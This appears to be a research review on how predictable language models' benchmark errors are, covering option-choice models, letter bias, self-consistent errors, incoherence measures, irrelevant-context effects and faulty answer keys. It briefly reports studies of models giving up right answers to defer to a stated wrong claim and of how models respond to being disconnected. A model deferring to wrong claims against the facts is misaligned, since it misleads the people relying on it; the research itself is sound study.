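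Their method extends a formula that the statistician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972 for human tests. Each option has a baseline appeal and a slope, which determines how its appeal changes with ability. The probability of choosing an option is

exp(slope × ability + baseline) / the sum of the same expression over all options

An invented question shows how this can affect errors. Its correct option has a slope of 1.0 and a baseline of 0.5. A tempting wrong option has a slope of 0.2 and a baseline of 0.3, and two silly ones each have a slope of −0.6 and a baseline of −0.4. Ability is measured in standard deviations from the average.

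| Ability | Chance of being right | Share of errors on the tempting option | Agreement of two such models when both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15% | 31% | 0.33 |
| 0 | 38% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 65% | 69% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 0.71 |

The models in this example choose independently of each other, and their agreement still more than doubles. Better models rule out the implausible options, so they have fewer wrong answers left to choose from when they err. Kim and colleagues likewise note that some wrong answers may be "closer" to correct and that more accurate models may prefer them. If so, agreement can rise even among models that share no flaw, and a forecaster who knows the subject would find the errors of strong models easier to predict. A faulty answer key is an alternative explanation, since capable models will all "err" in the same way if the key is wrong.

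Fei and colleagues provide evidence that models' wrong choices change with ability. Using only the wrong answers, they ranked the models in nearly the same order as when they used all the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.943. The popular-answer predictor should therefore poll models about as capable as the one under study, because strong models may not make the most common mistake among weak models.

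These results may not apply to models that reason at length before they answer, which many people now use. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning and read the probabilities of the options immediately after the question. An error at the end of a long calculation may look quite different from one made without any reasoning steps.

### Misconceptions that people share

A wrong option may be tempting because many people believe it. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so many models could pick up the same widespread misconception even if their developers never shared data. Writers of multiple-choice questions also often choose wrong options they expect to attract students.

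*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) starts with an analogy to students in an exam. Two students who repeatedly choose the same wrong options may have misunderstood the material in the same way, or they may have misread an ambiguous question. Xu and colleagues turn this into a measure called misclassification agreement, which applies Cohen's kappa to two systems' answers on only the items both got wrong.

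Xu and colleagues tested their measure on image and video classifiers, including comparisons with people, so their results are not evidence about language models. The measure would also need adjusting for multiple-choice questions. Suppose two unrelated models choose at random among three wrong options, and each of the four letters is correct equally often. The models agree on a third of their shared errors. But kappa calculates chance agreement only from how often each model uses each letter, which gives a quarter. The two models would therefore score (1/3 − 1/4) / (3/4) = 0.11 instead of 0.

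Researchers could test whether misconceptions explain the models' errors by comparing the share of students who chose each wrong option with the models' choices on the same questions. A match would show that a teacher who knows the usual mistakes could predict the models' errors too. It wouldn't show where the models picked up the mistakes, because a difficult question can lead students and models to the same wrong answer independently.

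### A preference for one answer letter

Some errors are predictable for a reason unrelated to the question's subject. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 500 MMLU questions to Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and it answered "A" 81% of the time. It was accurate when the correct answer was "A" and did worse than random guessing otherwise.

This makes its wrong answers very easy to predict. It answered "A" about 405 times, but "A" was correct on roughly 125 questions, so at least 280 of those answers were wrong. On the other 375 questions, where "A" was incorrect, a forecaster who always guessed "A" would have predicted at least about three quarters of the model's errors without reading the questions.

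Ali tested whether models get the same questions right and wrong because they lack the same knowledge. The experiment used 24 models from ten families, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, all from 2024. Each model answered every question four times, with the options shifted by one letter each time. The wording of the question and its options did not change, so errors caused by a gap in knowledge should recur on the same questions in any order, while a model that prefers a letter should keep choosing it whichever option it labels.

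For each order of the options, Ali recorded which questions each model got right and looked for groups of questions that the same models tended to get right together. The strongest pattern was overall skill, and the second strongest followed the letter of the correct option. After the options were rotated, a question's position in this second pattern correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the typical position of questions that had the same correct letter before the rotation. It correlated at only −0.06 to 0.16 with the question's own previous position.

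The second pattern depended heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without it, the pattern was no stronger than differences in skill and random guessing could produce, though a smaller irregularity remained. Removing any other single model hardly changed the pattern. So one weak model with a strong preference can make 24 models appear to share a gap in their knowledge.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference passes this test at most once in 256 questions. The remaining excess was barely significant, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one from each group of closely related models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

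Ali's analysis used only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it didn't measure how often models chose the same wrong option. Letter preferences can raise that rate too. Suppose two models guess on questions where "A" is wrong, and each puts 60% of its wrong guesses on "A" and 20% on each of the other two wrong letters. They would agree on 44% of their shared errors, compared with 33% for models without a preference. Letter preferences are unlikely to explain why accurate models agree more, unless those models have stronger preferences than weak models do. Gemma-2-9B, for example, was about equally accurate whichever letter was correct.

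The problem also affects larger models. Ding shuffled the answer options on GPQA and found that part of the apparent confidence came from the options' position. Fei and colleagues' formula gives each model a constant preference for certain positions and a separate guessing habit that takes over as questions become too hard for it. The simplest check for a forecaster is to ask the model again with the options in a different order. Choosing the same wrong text again means the model was responding to the content, while choosing the same letter means it was responding to the position.

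### Answers without options

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of wrong answers, so k and the chance level of 1/(k − 1) are undefined. There is also no obvious way to decide when two answers are the same. If one model replies "1917" and another replies "It ended in the autumn of 1917", a text comparison would count these as two different errors. A forecaster who predicted "1917" would be marked wrong on the second reply, despite having foreseen the error.

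Researchers have to group free-text answers by meaning before they can count which wrong answer is most common. If the groups are too narrow, errors look more varied than they are. Groups that are too broad make errors look easier to predict, because a vague forecast can often be right if, for example, "a bird" and "a penguin" count as the same answer. Goel and colleagues limited their similarity measure to multiple-choice questions partly because existing methods for comparing free text are sensitive to wording and style. AIME competition problems avoid most of this difficulty because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

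Using a language model to mark the answers can also hide mistakes that it shares with the models being tested. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for the others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. A study of predictability would therefore miss these common mistakes, which a forecaster has the best chance of predicting.

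### From shared errors to the errors of one model

Agreement between models is only indirect evidence that anyone can predict a particular model's wrong answers. Studies of agreement use questions that both models got wrong, but a model also errs on questions that few others get wrong. Suppose a model errs on 100 four-option questions, and a forecaster tries to predict which wrong answer it gave to each. On 60 of them, many other models also err, and their most common wrong answer matches the model's 70% of the time, so the forecaster can expect 42 hits by choosing it. On the other 40, almost every other model is right, so the forecaster guesses among the three wrong options and can expect about 13 hits. The overall hit rate is about 55%.

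The rate falls further if the forecaster doesn't know that the model will err. Without an answer key, the forecaster could predict the most common answer among the other models, right or wrong. But if 70% of the wrong answers fall on one option, that option is more common than the correct answer only when fewer than 41% of the other models are right. On all the other questions, the forecaster would predict the correct answer and miss the error.

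Low agreement doesn't show that a model's errors are unpredictable, either. Llama-3.2-1B differed from the other models in its strong preference for "A", yet a forecaster who had seen its earlier replies could predict most of its wrong answers on questions where "A" was wrong. A model might also make the same false claim whenever a subject comes up, even though no other model makes it.

The method of Fei and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, because its forecast for a model on a given question could draw on both the model's replies to other questions and other models' replies to the same question. They hid a fifth of the results at a time and predicted them from the rest. The method correctly predicted whether the model would be right in 84.0% of cases, compared with 82.3% for the best method that used only right and wrong marks, so knowing which wrong options models choose helps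 a little even with this easier forecast. To show how well the wrong answers themselves can be predicted, a study should report how often the method picks the model's actual answer on the questions it got wrong, alongside how often the most popular wrong answer among models of similar ability would have matched.

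## Does a model repeat its own errors when asked again?

A forecaster who has seen a model get a question wrong can predict the same wrong answer next time, but this works only if the model repeats itself. Suppose a model always gets a certain question wrong, giving one wrong answer 40% of the time, a second 35% and a third 25%. A forecaster who has seen one sample and predicts a repeat will be right 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²). A forecaster who knows the three percentages can always predict the first answer, but will still be right only 40% of the time. If the model instead gave one wrong answer 98% of the time, both forecasters would be right at least 96% of the time.

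### Errors that come back every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that never change. They tested nine open-weight models from 2024: five sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama models (1 to 70 billion). The models gave free-form answers to questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a collection of science questions.

Each model first gave its greedy answer, built by taking the most likely piece of text at every step. When that answer was wrong, Tan and colleagues sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Two answers counted as having the same meaning if each implied the other.

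Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, which repeat every time the question is asked. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. On questions like these, a forecaster who has seen a model's errors once should be able to predict more of a large model's errors the second time, as a share of the total, than a small model's.

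The strictness of the test makes it hard to say how much the forecaster gains. A wrong answer a model gives 95% of the time has only a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples, while one it gives 99% of the time has an 86% chance. If larger models concentrate more of their probability on one answer, the count of self-consistent errors could nearly double while the forecaster gains only about four percentage points. The low temperature also makes the samples more alike than they would be at a temperature of 1.

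A faulty answer key could also make correct answers look like repeated errors, but another result from the study suggests that this explains few of the cases. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If the key were usually wrong, Llama should have given the same answers as Qwen much more often.

This low overlap is compatible with the much higher agreement between models that are both known to be wrong, because the two figures are calculated differently. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including questions that the second model gets right, and it doesn't count questions on which the second model gives the same wrong answer only some of the time. Suppose one model makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions, and a second model is right on 65 of them and wrong on 35. On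 18 of the 35 it gives the first model's wrong answer, and on 10 of those 18 it does so in every sample. Tan and colleagues' method would give an overlap of 10%, yet the models agree on 18 of their 35 shared errors, or 51%. Free-text answers probably lower the overlap further, because they can be wrong in many more ways than multiple-choice answers.

### Why error detectors miss them

Tan and colleagues also tested programs meant to flag wrong answers, using four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one test set and all inconsistent in the other. Both sets had the same numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models and two collections of questions.

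| Detector | Evidence it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Average log-probability of the answer's text | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | Variety of meanings among ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Trained probe | The model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
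| Probe with a second model | Internal activity of both models | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost directly because of how the researchers selected the errors. An error that stays the same in 15 samples will usually stay the same in ten more, so the detector treats it as safe. Some correct answers vary, and the detector ranks them as more likely to be wrong than the errors, which can push AUROC below 0.5.

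The trained probe's weaker results are more informative. A probe is a small program that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. The selection of self-consistent errors did not require this activity to look similar to the activity for correct answers, yet the probe separated the two less well. When the researchers trained it on one collection of questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC on these errors was only 0.69 to 0.79.

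Adding a second model improved error detection because it often didn't make the same error. The second model was given the first model's answer, and another probe used the second model's internal activity. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have helped more because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

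Self-consistent errors are hard to detect, but someone with a record of the model's earlier replies and no answer key could predict them almost perfectly without knowing that they were wrong.

### Splitting error into a stable and a varying part

Tan and colleagues' two categories are coarse, because a wrong answer that appears in 14 of 15 samples counts as inconsistent, just like one that never recurs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead used a continuous measure to study whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically.

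In most of their experiments, they ran a model at least 30 times on each question and averaged its answers. Bias reflects how far this average is from the correct answer, and variance reflects how far individual answers are from the average. Together they make up the error:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model never departs from its average behaviour and 1 if all its error comes from variance. The main version for multiple-choice questions uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Another version uses squared differences, like the Brier score, and Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with both.

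The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and GPQA. For SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software, the researchers recorded which of a task's automated tests each attempt passed. They also asked questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

On MMLU and GPQA, the model answered each question three times with each of ten prompts, which contained different example questions. Some of the measured variance may therefore come from changes in the prompt rather than from random sampling.

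The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's samples at the median reasoning length, and the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Coding attempts that took more actions than usual showed the same pattern.

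Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling, rather than the cause of the variation. Averaging several answers also reduced the variation. For o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

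Error-incoherence did not change consistently with model size. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, it fell with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. It also tended to rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise with size in all three families.

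The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. But these models always chose their most likely output, so the variation came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

### How the ratio can rise with accuracy alone

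Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) challenged the trend with size in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* by running Hägele and colleagues' code on invented answers. Each row of the table describes nine answers to a question with three options. The last column is an additional calculation using the squared-difference formula.

| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, main version | Error-incoherence, squared differences |
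|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that gives the correct answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score, while an equally repetitive model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125.

This happens because the main version uses a geometric mean, which puts nearly all the weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the average looks perfect, so the bias disappears and all the error counts as variance. When each sample is a single letter, the ratio over a set of questions is roughly

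error-incoherence ≈ samples that differ from the model's most common answer to the question / wrong samples

In the second row, one sample differs from the most common answer and eight are wrong, so the ratio is 1/8. The version with squared differences is less extreme, but it also depends on accuracy. If every answer a model gives to a question is either correct or the same wrong answer, this ratio equals the model's accuracy on that question. For the same reason, the ratio for a single software test in the coding experiment equals the share of attempts that pass it.

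The ratio can be higher for a model that changes its answers less often. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. The weaker model is always right on 40 questions, always gives the same wrong answer on another 40, and is right in six samples out of ten on the other 20. It gives 480 wrong answers, and 80 of its answers differ from its most common answer to the question, so the ratio is 80/480, or 0.17. The stronger model is always right on 80 questions, always gives the same wrong answer on ten, and is right in six samples out of ten on the last ten. It gives 140 wrong answers, and 40 of its answers differ from its most common answer, so its ratio is 40/140, or 0.29.

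This objection applies less to the result on reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, so more of their samples were wrong. With single-letter answers, the ratio could then rise only if the number of samples that differed from the most common answer grew even faster. Accuracy was similar in long and short attempts at the same question, so it can't explain much of the difference between them either.

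Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They used the fifth of MMLU questions on which each family's largest model reasoned longest. The measures were:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are more varied;
- how often two samples disagree;
- how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer;
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

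All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on GPQA.

The first three measures don't use the answer key, so they can fall just because a model is right more often. Suppose a model is always right on 60% of questions and picks at random among three wrong options on the rest. Two of its samples disagree 27% of the time. If it were always right on 90% of questions instead, its samples would disagree only 7% of the time, even though its errors would be just as random.

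The fourth measure uses the answer key, but it covers only questions that the model usually gets right, so it leaves out the model's stable errors. A forecaster can't tell from either the rise in error-incoherence or the fall in the other four measures whether a larger model's wrong answers are more likely to recur.

The same problem affects the paper's main experiment, in which 16 chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, answered 175 questions 20 times each. Another model sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another. On average, the chat models' answers to a question varied as much as if they had been split evenly among 1.06 positions, where 1 would mean no contradictions. But Graham and colleagues deliberately chose clear questions with high stakes or an obviously preferable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. A model that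 nearly always gives the sensible answer will be consistent on these questions, even if its errors vary from one attempt to the next.

### Measuring repetition among the errors alone

Two measures calculated only on errors come closer to what a forecaster needs. Neither comes from the papers discussed here, and the figures below are new calculations from Graham and colleagues' invented counts.

For one question, let e be the share of samples that are wrong, and let S be the sum of the squared shares of the different wrong answers. Then

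recurrence = S / e

match = S / e²

Recurrence is the chance that, after a wrong answer, the next sample gives the same wrong answer. Match is the chance that two samples give the same answer when both are wrong. If nine samples contain four correct answers, three of one wrong answer and two of another, the error rate e is 5/9, and the chance S that two samples give the same wrong answer is (3/9)² + (2/9)² = 13/81. Recurrence is then S/e = 13/45, or about 0.29, and match is S/e² = 13/25, or 0.52.

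| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Recurrence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Recurrence equals match multiplied by e, so it depends on how often the model gets the question wrong. In the first row, the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, but it will probably be right next time. Recurrence is useful for predicting whether an observed error will come back. Match is better for comparing the errors of two models, because it doesn't change when a model errs less often but divides its errors among the wrong answers in the same proportions.

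Match has to be compared with the level expected from random choice. With two wrong options, that level is 0.50, so a match of 0.52 is almost no evidence of a stable error. With nine, it is 0.11, and the same match would show that the model strongly prefers some wrong answers to others.

Researchers can combine questions by summing S over all of them and dividing by the sum of e for recurrence or the sum of e² for match. Questions that the model often gets wrong then count most toward match.

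These formulas treat the counts as exact probabilities. With only a few samples they overstate repetition, because they also compare each sample with itself. Comparing each sample only with the others corrects this. For the counts of four, three and two, recurrence falls from 0.29 to 0.20 and match from 0.52 to 0.40. The first row of the table has only one wrong sample, so match can't be estimated. Accurate models therefore need many more samples. If a model gets a question wrong 1% of the time, it takes 200 samples on average to see two wrong answers.

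Hägele and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could calculate both measures for the models they studied. The results would show directly whether larger models repeat their wrong answers more often, and whether longer reasoning makes those answers more varied.

### When irrelevant text changes the answer

In ordinary use, a question often comes with other text, such as an earlier conversation or a long document. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether irrelevant text changes which questions a model gets right. They put about 10,000 tokens (small pieces of text) of nonsense words before each question. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and twice with each of ten different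 texts.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how much the model's success rate changed on each question. Instability is the average size of these changes, whether up or down. They also reported the average fall among the tenth of questions with the largest falls. They corrected both figures by subtracting an estimate of what random sampling would produce. The table shows results for six of the eight models on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy is a percentage, and the other figures are percentage points.

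| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had similar accuracy without the extra text, but GPT-5.4 was much less stable. Low accuracy can still limit the instability score. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right 3.8% of the time and so had few correct answers to lose.

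Instability may also understate the effect of individual texts. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results across all ten texts before measuring the change, so if five texts helped on a question and five hurt equally, that question would count as unchanged.

Results from other models were little help in predicting on which questions a model's success rate would change. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. A model's success rate tended to change more on questions where the model was already uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.21, but this uncertainty didn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall.

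Earlier results from the same model were somewhat more useful. For GPT-5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. Even ten tokens of irrelevant text had some effect, but the resulting changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens. A forecaster would therefore need to have seen the model answer the question with similar text around it.

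Most of the models in the main test answered without reasoning, and the others used their lowest reasoning setting. Reasoning made answers more stable. When Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to work step by step on MMLU-Pro, its instability dropped from 4.3 to 1.3, and its average fall in the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 points to 6.4. Some later training made answers less stable. On MMLU, the version of Gemma 4 12B trained to follow instructions was 20 points more accurate than the base model, but its average fall in the worst tenth was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base model.

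The study measured only whether answers were right or wrong. If a model replaced one wrong answer with another, its success rate would not change, so the results don't show how often a model repeated the same wrong answer.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) measured whether models gave the same answer when asked the same question again. It tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The models answered each version five times at temperature zero. The consistency score is 1 if all five answers are the same, and each change of answer lowers it by 0.2. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points but had almost no effect on average consistency.

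The passage lowered the consistency score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by 0.017 for models without a reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that models without reasoning repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models change their answers.

The evidence for this is limited. An increase of 0.017 means about one fewer change of answer in every twelve sets of five runs, and only five models had no reasoning mode. The score also combines repeated correct answers with repeated wrong ones. Akimitsu's explanation is plausible because these five models became less accurate without becoming less consistent, but testing it would require measuring how often wrong answers alone are repeated.

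## Can the errors of weak and strong models be compared fairly?

The prediction rate on errors leaves out the questions a model gets right, so high accuracy no longer inflates it directly. But two models rarely err on the same questions. A stronger model errs on fewer, usually harder questions, so a difference in this rate may come from the questions rather than the models.

Suppose a weak and a strong model each answer 1,000 questions, some easy and some hard. For both models, a predictor correctly predicts 70% of the errors on easy questions, where the mistakes are familiar, and 20% of those on hard questions, where wrong answers vary more.

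| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| Errors on easy questions | 200 | 10 |
| Errors on hard questions | 200 | 40 |
| Easy errors named (70%) | 140 | 7 |
| Hard errors named (20%) | 40 | 8 |
| Prediction rate on errors | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The strong model looks 15 points less predictable only because four fifths of its errors fall on hard questions. If easy and hard questions had equal weight, both models would score 0.45.

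The same problem can make a strong model look more predictable. If the hard questions had tempting wrong answers, the predictor might predict 70% of the errors on them and only 20% of the errors on easy questions. The weak model would still score 0.45, but the strong model would score 0.60.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) contains a real example of mixing questions in this way. It compared models' accuracy on various topics with a measure based on the geometry of their internal representations. Within each language, the correlations were consistently negative and often moderate or strong. With all the languages pooled, the correlation was only weakly negative, because some languages were harder for the models than others.

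### Using only the questions both models miss

The simplest remedy is to compare the two models on the questions that both get wrong. Suppose the strong model gets 50 questions wrong, and the weak model also gets 40 of those wrong. If the predictor is tested on those 40 questions for both models, a difference in its success can't come from the choice of questions.

The comparison leaves out 360 of the weak model's 400 errors, including nearly all those on easy questions, so the result applies only to questions hard enough for the strong model to get wrong.

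This remedy also works only within a pair of models. Two strong models share errors mostly on hard questions, while two weak models share many errors on easy ones. Kim and colleagues found that accurate pairs chose the same wrong option more often, but the pairs they compared shared errors on different questions.

### Matching on difficulty

Researchers can keep more of the errors by sorting questions into levels of difficulty and comparing the models within each level. A model's own answer shouldn't count toward a question's difficulty, because then every error would make its question look harder. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, avoid this by measuring difficulty by the share of the other models that answer correctly.

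Researchers tested whether four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would give up a right answer after reading a claim that someone else had chosen a particular wrong option. On English questions, the models switched to that option 6.6% of the time when the question was easy and 27.8% when it was hard. They switched more often on questions in four Indian languages, which came from a different and harder benchmark. The gap between English and the Indian languages remained within each difficulty level, at 9.5 percentage points on easy questions and 17.1 on hard ones.

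The difficulty score was based on only three other models, so it could take just four values. A question that all three miss may be moderately hard or nearly impossible, and a strong model will err more often on the nearly impossible ones, so some of the selection problem remains within each difficulty level. There were also few hard English questions that a model had first answered correctly, so the 27.8% figure has a wide confidence interval, from 13.9% to 41.7%.

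Models' own ratings of how hard each question is are a poor guide, although collecting them would take less work. Akimitsu had models rate the economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The ratings picked out the hardest problems but hardly separated the rest. Accuracy was about 67% in each of the two quarters rated easiest, 59% in the next and 38% in the quarter rated hardest.

In another study, matching on difficulty removed most of the effect. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the same questions in seven languages and compared the written reasoning step by step. They looked at pairs of replies that ended in the same answer, with one reply in English and the other in Chinese or Spanish. The shared answer was right in 11,176 pairs and wrong in 225.

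The reasoning was less similar when the shared answer was wrong. The effect size was 0.293, which is the chance that a random right pair is more similar than a random wrong pair, minus the chance of the reverse. This difference may reflect which questions the pairs came from, rather than dissimilar reasoning being a sign of error, because 85% of the right pairs came from questions that the model answered correctly in all seven languages, while a wrong pair can only come from a question that it answered correctly in five or fewer.

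Sun and colleagues therefore compared wrong pairs only with right pairs from questions the model had answered correctly in the same number of languages. The effect fell by three quarters, to 0.073, with an interval from −0.061 to 0.209. When they also compared only pairs from the same benchmark, it fell to 0.016. They conclude that dissimilar reasoning is a sign of hard questions, where shared errors are common, rather than of errors themselves.

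They also call the matched figure a lower bound, because their measure of difficulty counts right answers, so matching on it removes some of the difference they were looking for. A study of predictable errors would face the same problem. Many models may miss a question because one wrong option is tempting, and matching on the number of models that miss it would then remove part of the predictability under study. Reporting the difference before and after matching at least shows how much the adjustment changes it.

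### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A count of right answers depends on which models happened to take the test. Item response models, which come from educational testing, avoid this by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model at the same time. In a common version,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A question's slope determines how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With a slope of 1, a model of ability 0 misses 27% of questions of difficulty −1 and 88% of questions of difficulty 2. A model of ability 2 misses 5% and 50% of the same questions. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds, the harder questions make up 77% of the weak model's errors and 91% of the strong model's.

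Once each question has a difficulty score, a regression on all the errors of both models can estimate how the chance of naming an error depends on the question's difficulty and on which model made the error. The effect of which model made the error is the difference between the models at equal difficulty. The method is weaker for easy questions, because strong models make few errors on them and the estimate there relies on the shape the researcher assumed for the curve.

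Good estimates of question difficulty require many models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used 1,000 open-weight models and all 14,042 MMLU questions. When the models were split at random into two halves, the difficulties estimated from each half had a correlation of 0.99. Difficulty could not be estimated well from the text alone, since even a program that converted each question and its options into numbers could explain only about 13% of the variation in difficulty.

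A single scale is also an approximation. Paquin and Jain estimated a high correlation, 0.965, between ability in science and mathematics and ability in other subjects, but some questions will still be harder for a model with an unusual balance of skills than their place on the scale suggests. The scale also measures only how hard questions are to answer correctly. Two equally difficult questions may differ greatly in how tempting their wrong options are, and so in how hard it is to guess which wrong answer a model will give.

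### How many errors are enough

Suppose a predictor correctly identifies about half of each model's errors. On 1,000 questions, a model that scores 60% makes 400 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for that share is about ±5 points. A model that scores 95% makes 50 errors, so its interval is about ±14 points. The margin of error for the difference between the two models is about 15 points. The gap between 0.45 and 0.30 in the opening example would only just exceed chance, even before any matching reduced the number of errors.

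Estimating the strong model's rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 400 errors, which means 8,000 questions at 95% accuracy and 40,000 at 99%.

Asking the same questions repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because it produces more answers but no new questions. Related questions also add less information than unrelated ones. MMLU's questions were written in blocks by subject, and Paquin and Jain argue that for their analysis the effective sample size was closer to the number of subjects (57) than to the number of questions (14,042). If a strong model makes most of its 50 errors in two or three subjects, the true margin of error is wider than 14 points.

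### When the answer key is wrong

An apparent error may also be a right answer to a question with a faulty answer key. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a test of 1,000 questions has 20 with faulty keys. A model that scores 95% has 50 apparent errors, and if it answered all 20 of those questions correctly, 40% of its apparent errors are right answers. A model that scores 60% has 400 apparent errors, so at most 5% of them can be right answers.

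Anyone who can solve the questions will predict these "errors". Suppose a predictor identifies every right answer that was marked wrong, but only 20% of the real errors. For the strong model, it predicts 20 right answers marked wrong and 6 of the 30 real errors, or 26 of 50 apparent errors (0.52). If the weak model is right on 12 of the 20 miskeyed questions, the predictor identifies those 12 and about 78 of the 388 real errors, or about 90 of 400 apparent errors (0.22). The strong model's errors appear far more predictable, although the predictor identifies only 20% of the real errors for both models.

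Faulty answer keys also inflate measures of agreement between models, slightly at middling accuracy and severely near the top of a benchmark. If two models answered four-option questions independently and spread their wrong answers evenly, their CAPA would be 0 with a perfect key. With 2% of the key wrong, it would be 0.02 if both models scored 60%, 0.06 if both scored 80%, and 0.38 if both scored 95%.

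### What audits have found

The usual estimate is that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, a figure that Paquin and Jain take from a 2025 audit by Gema and colleagues. The rate depends on which questions are in the sample. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used 373 MMLU questions that experts had reviewed and found only nine of them (2.4%) to be flawed. It also tested automatic warning signs based on models' probabilities. These caught between 22% and 44% of the nine, so a benchmark cleaned with such signs alone could keep most of its flawed questions.

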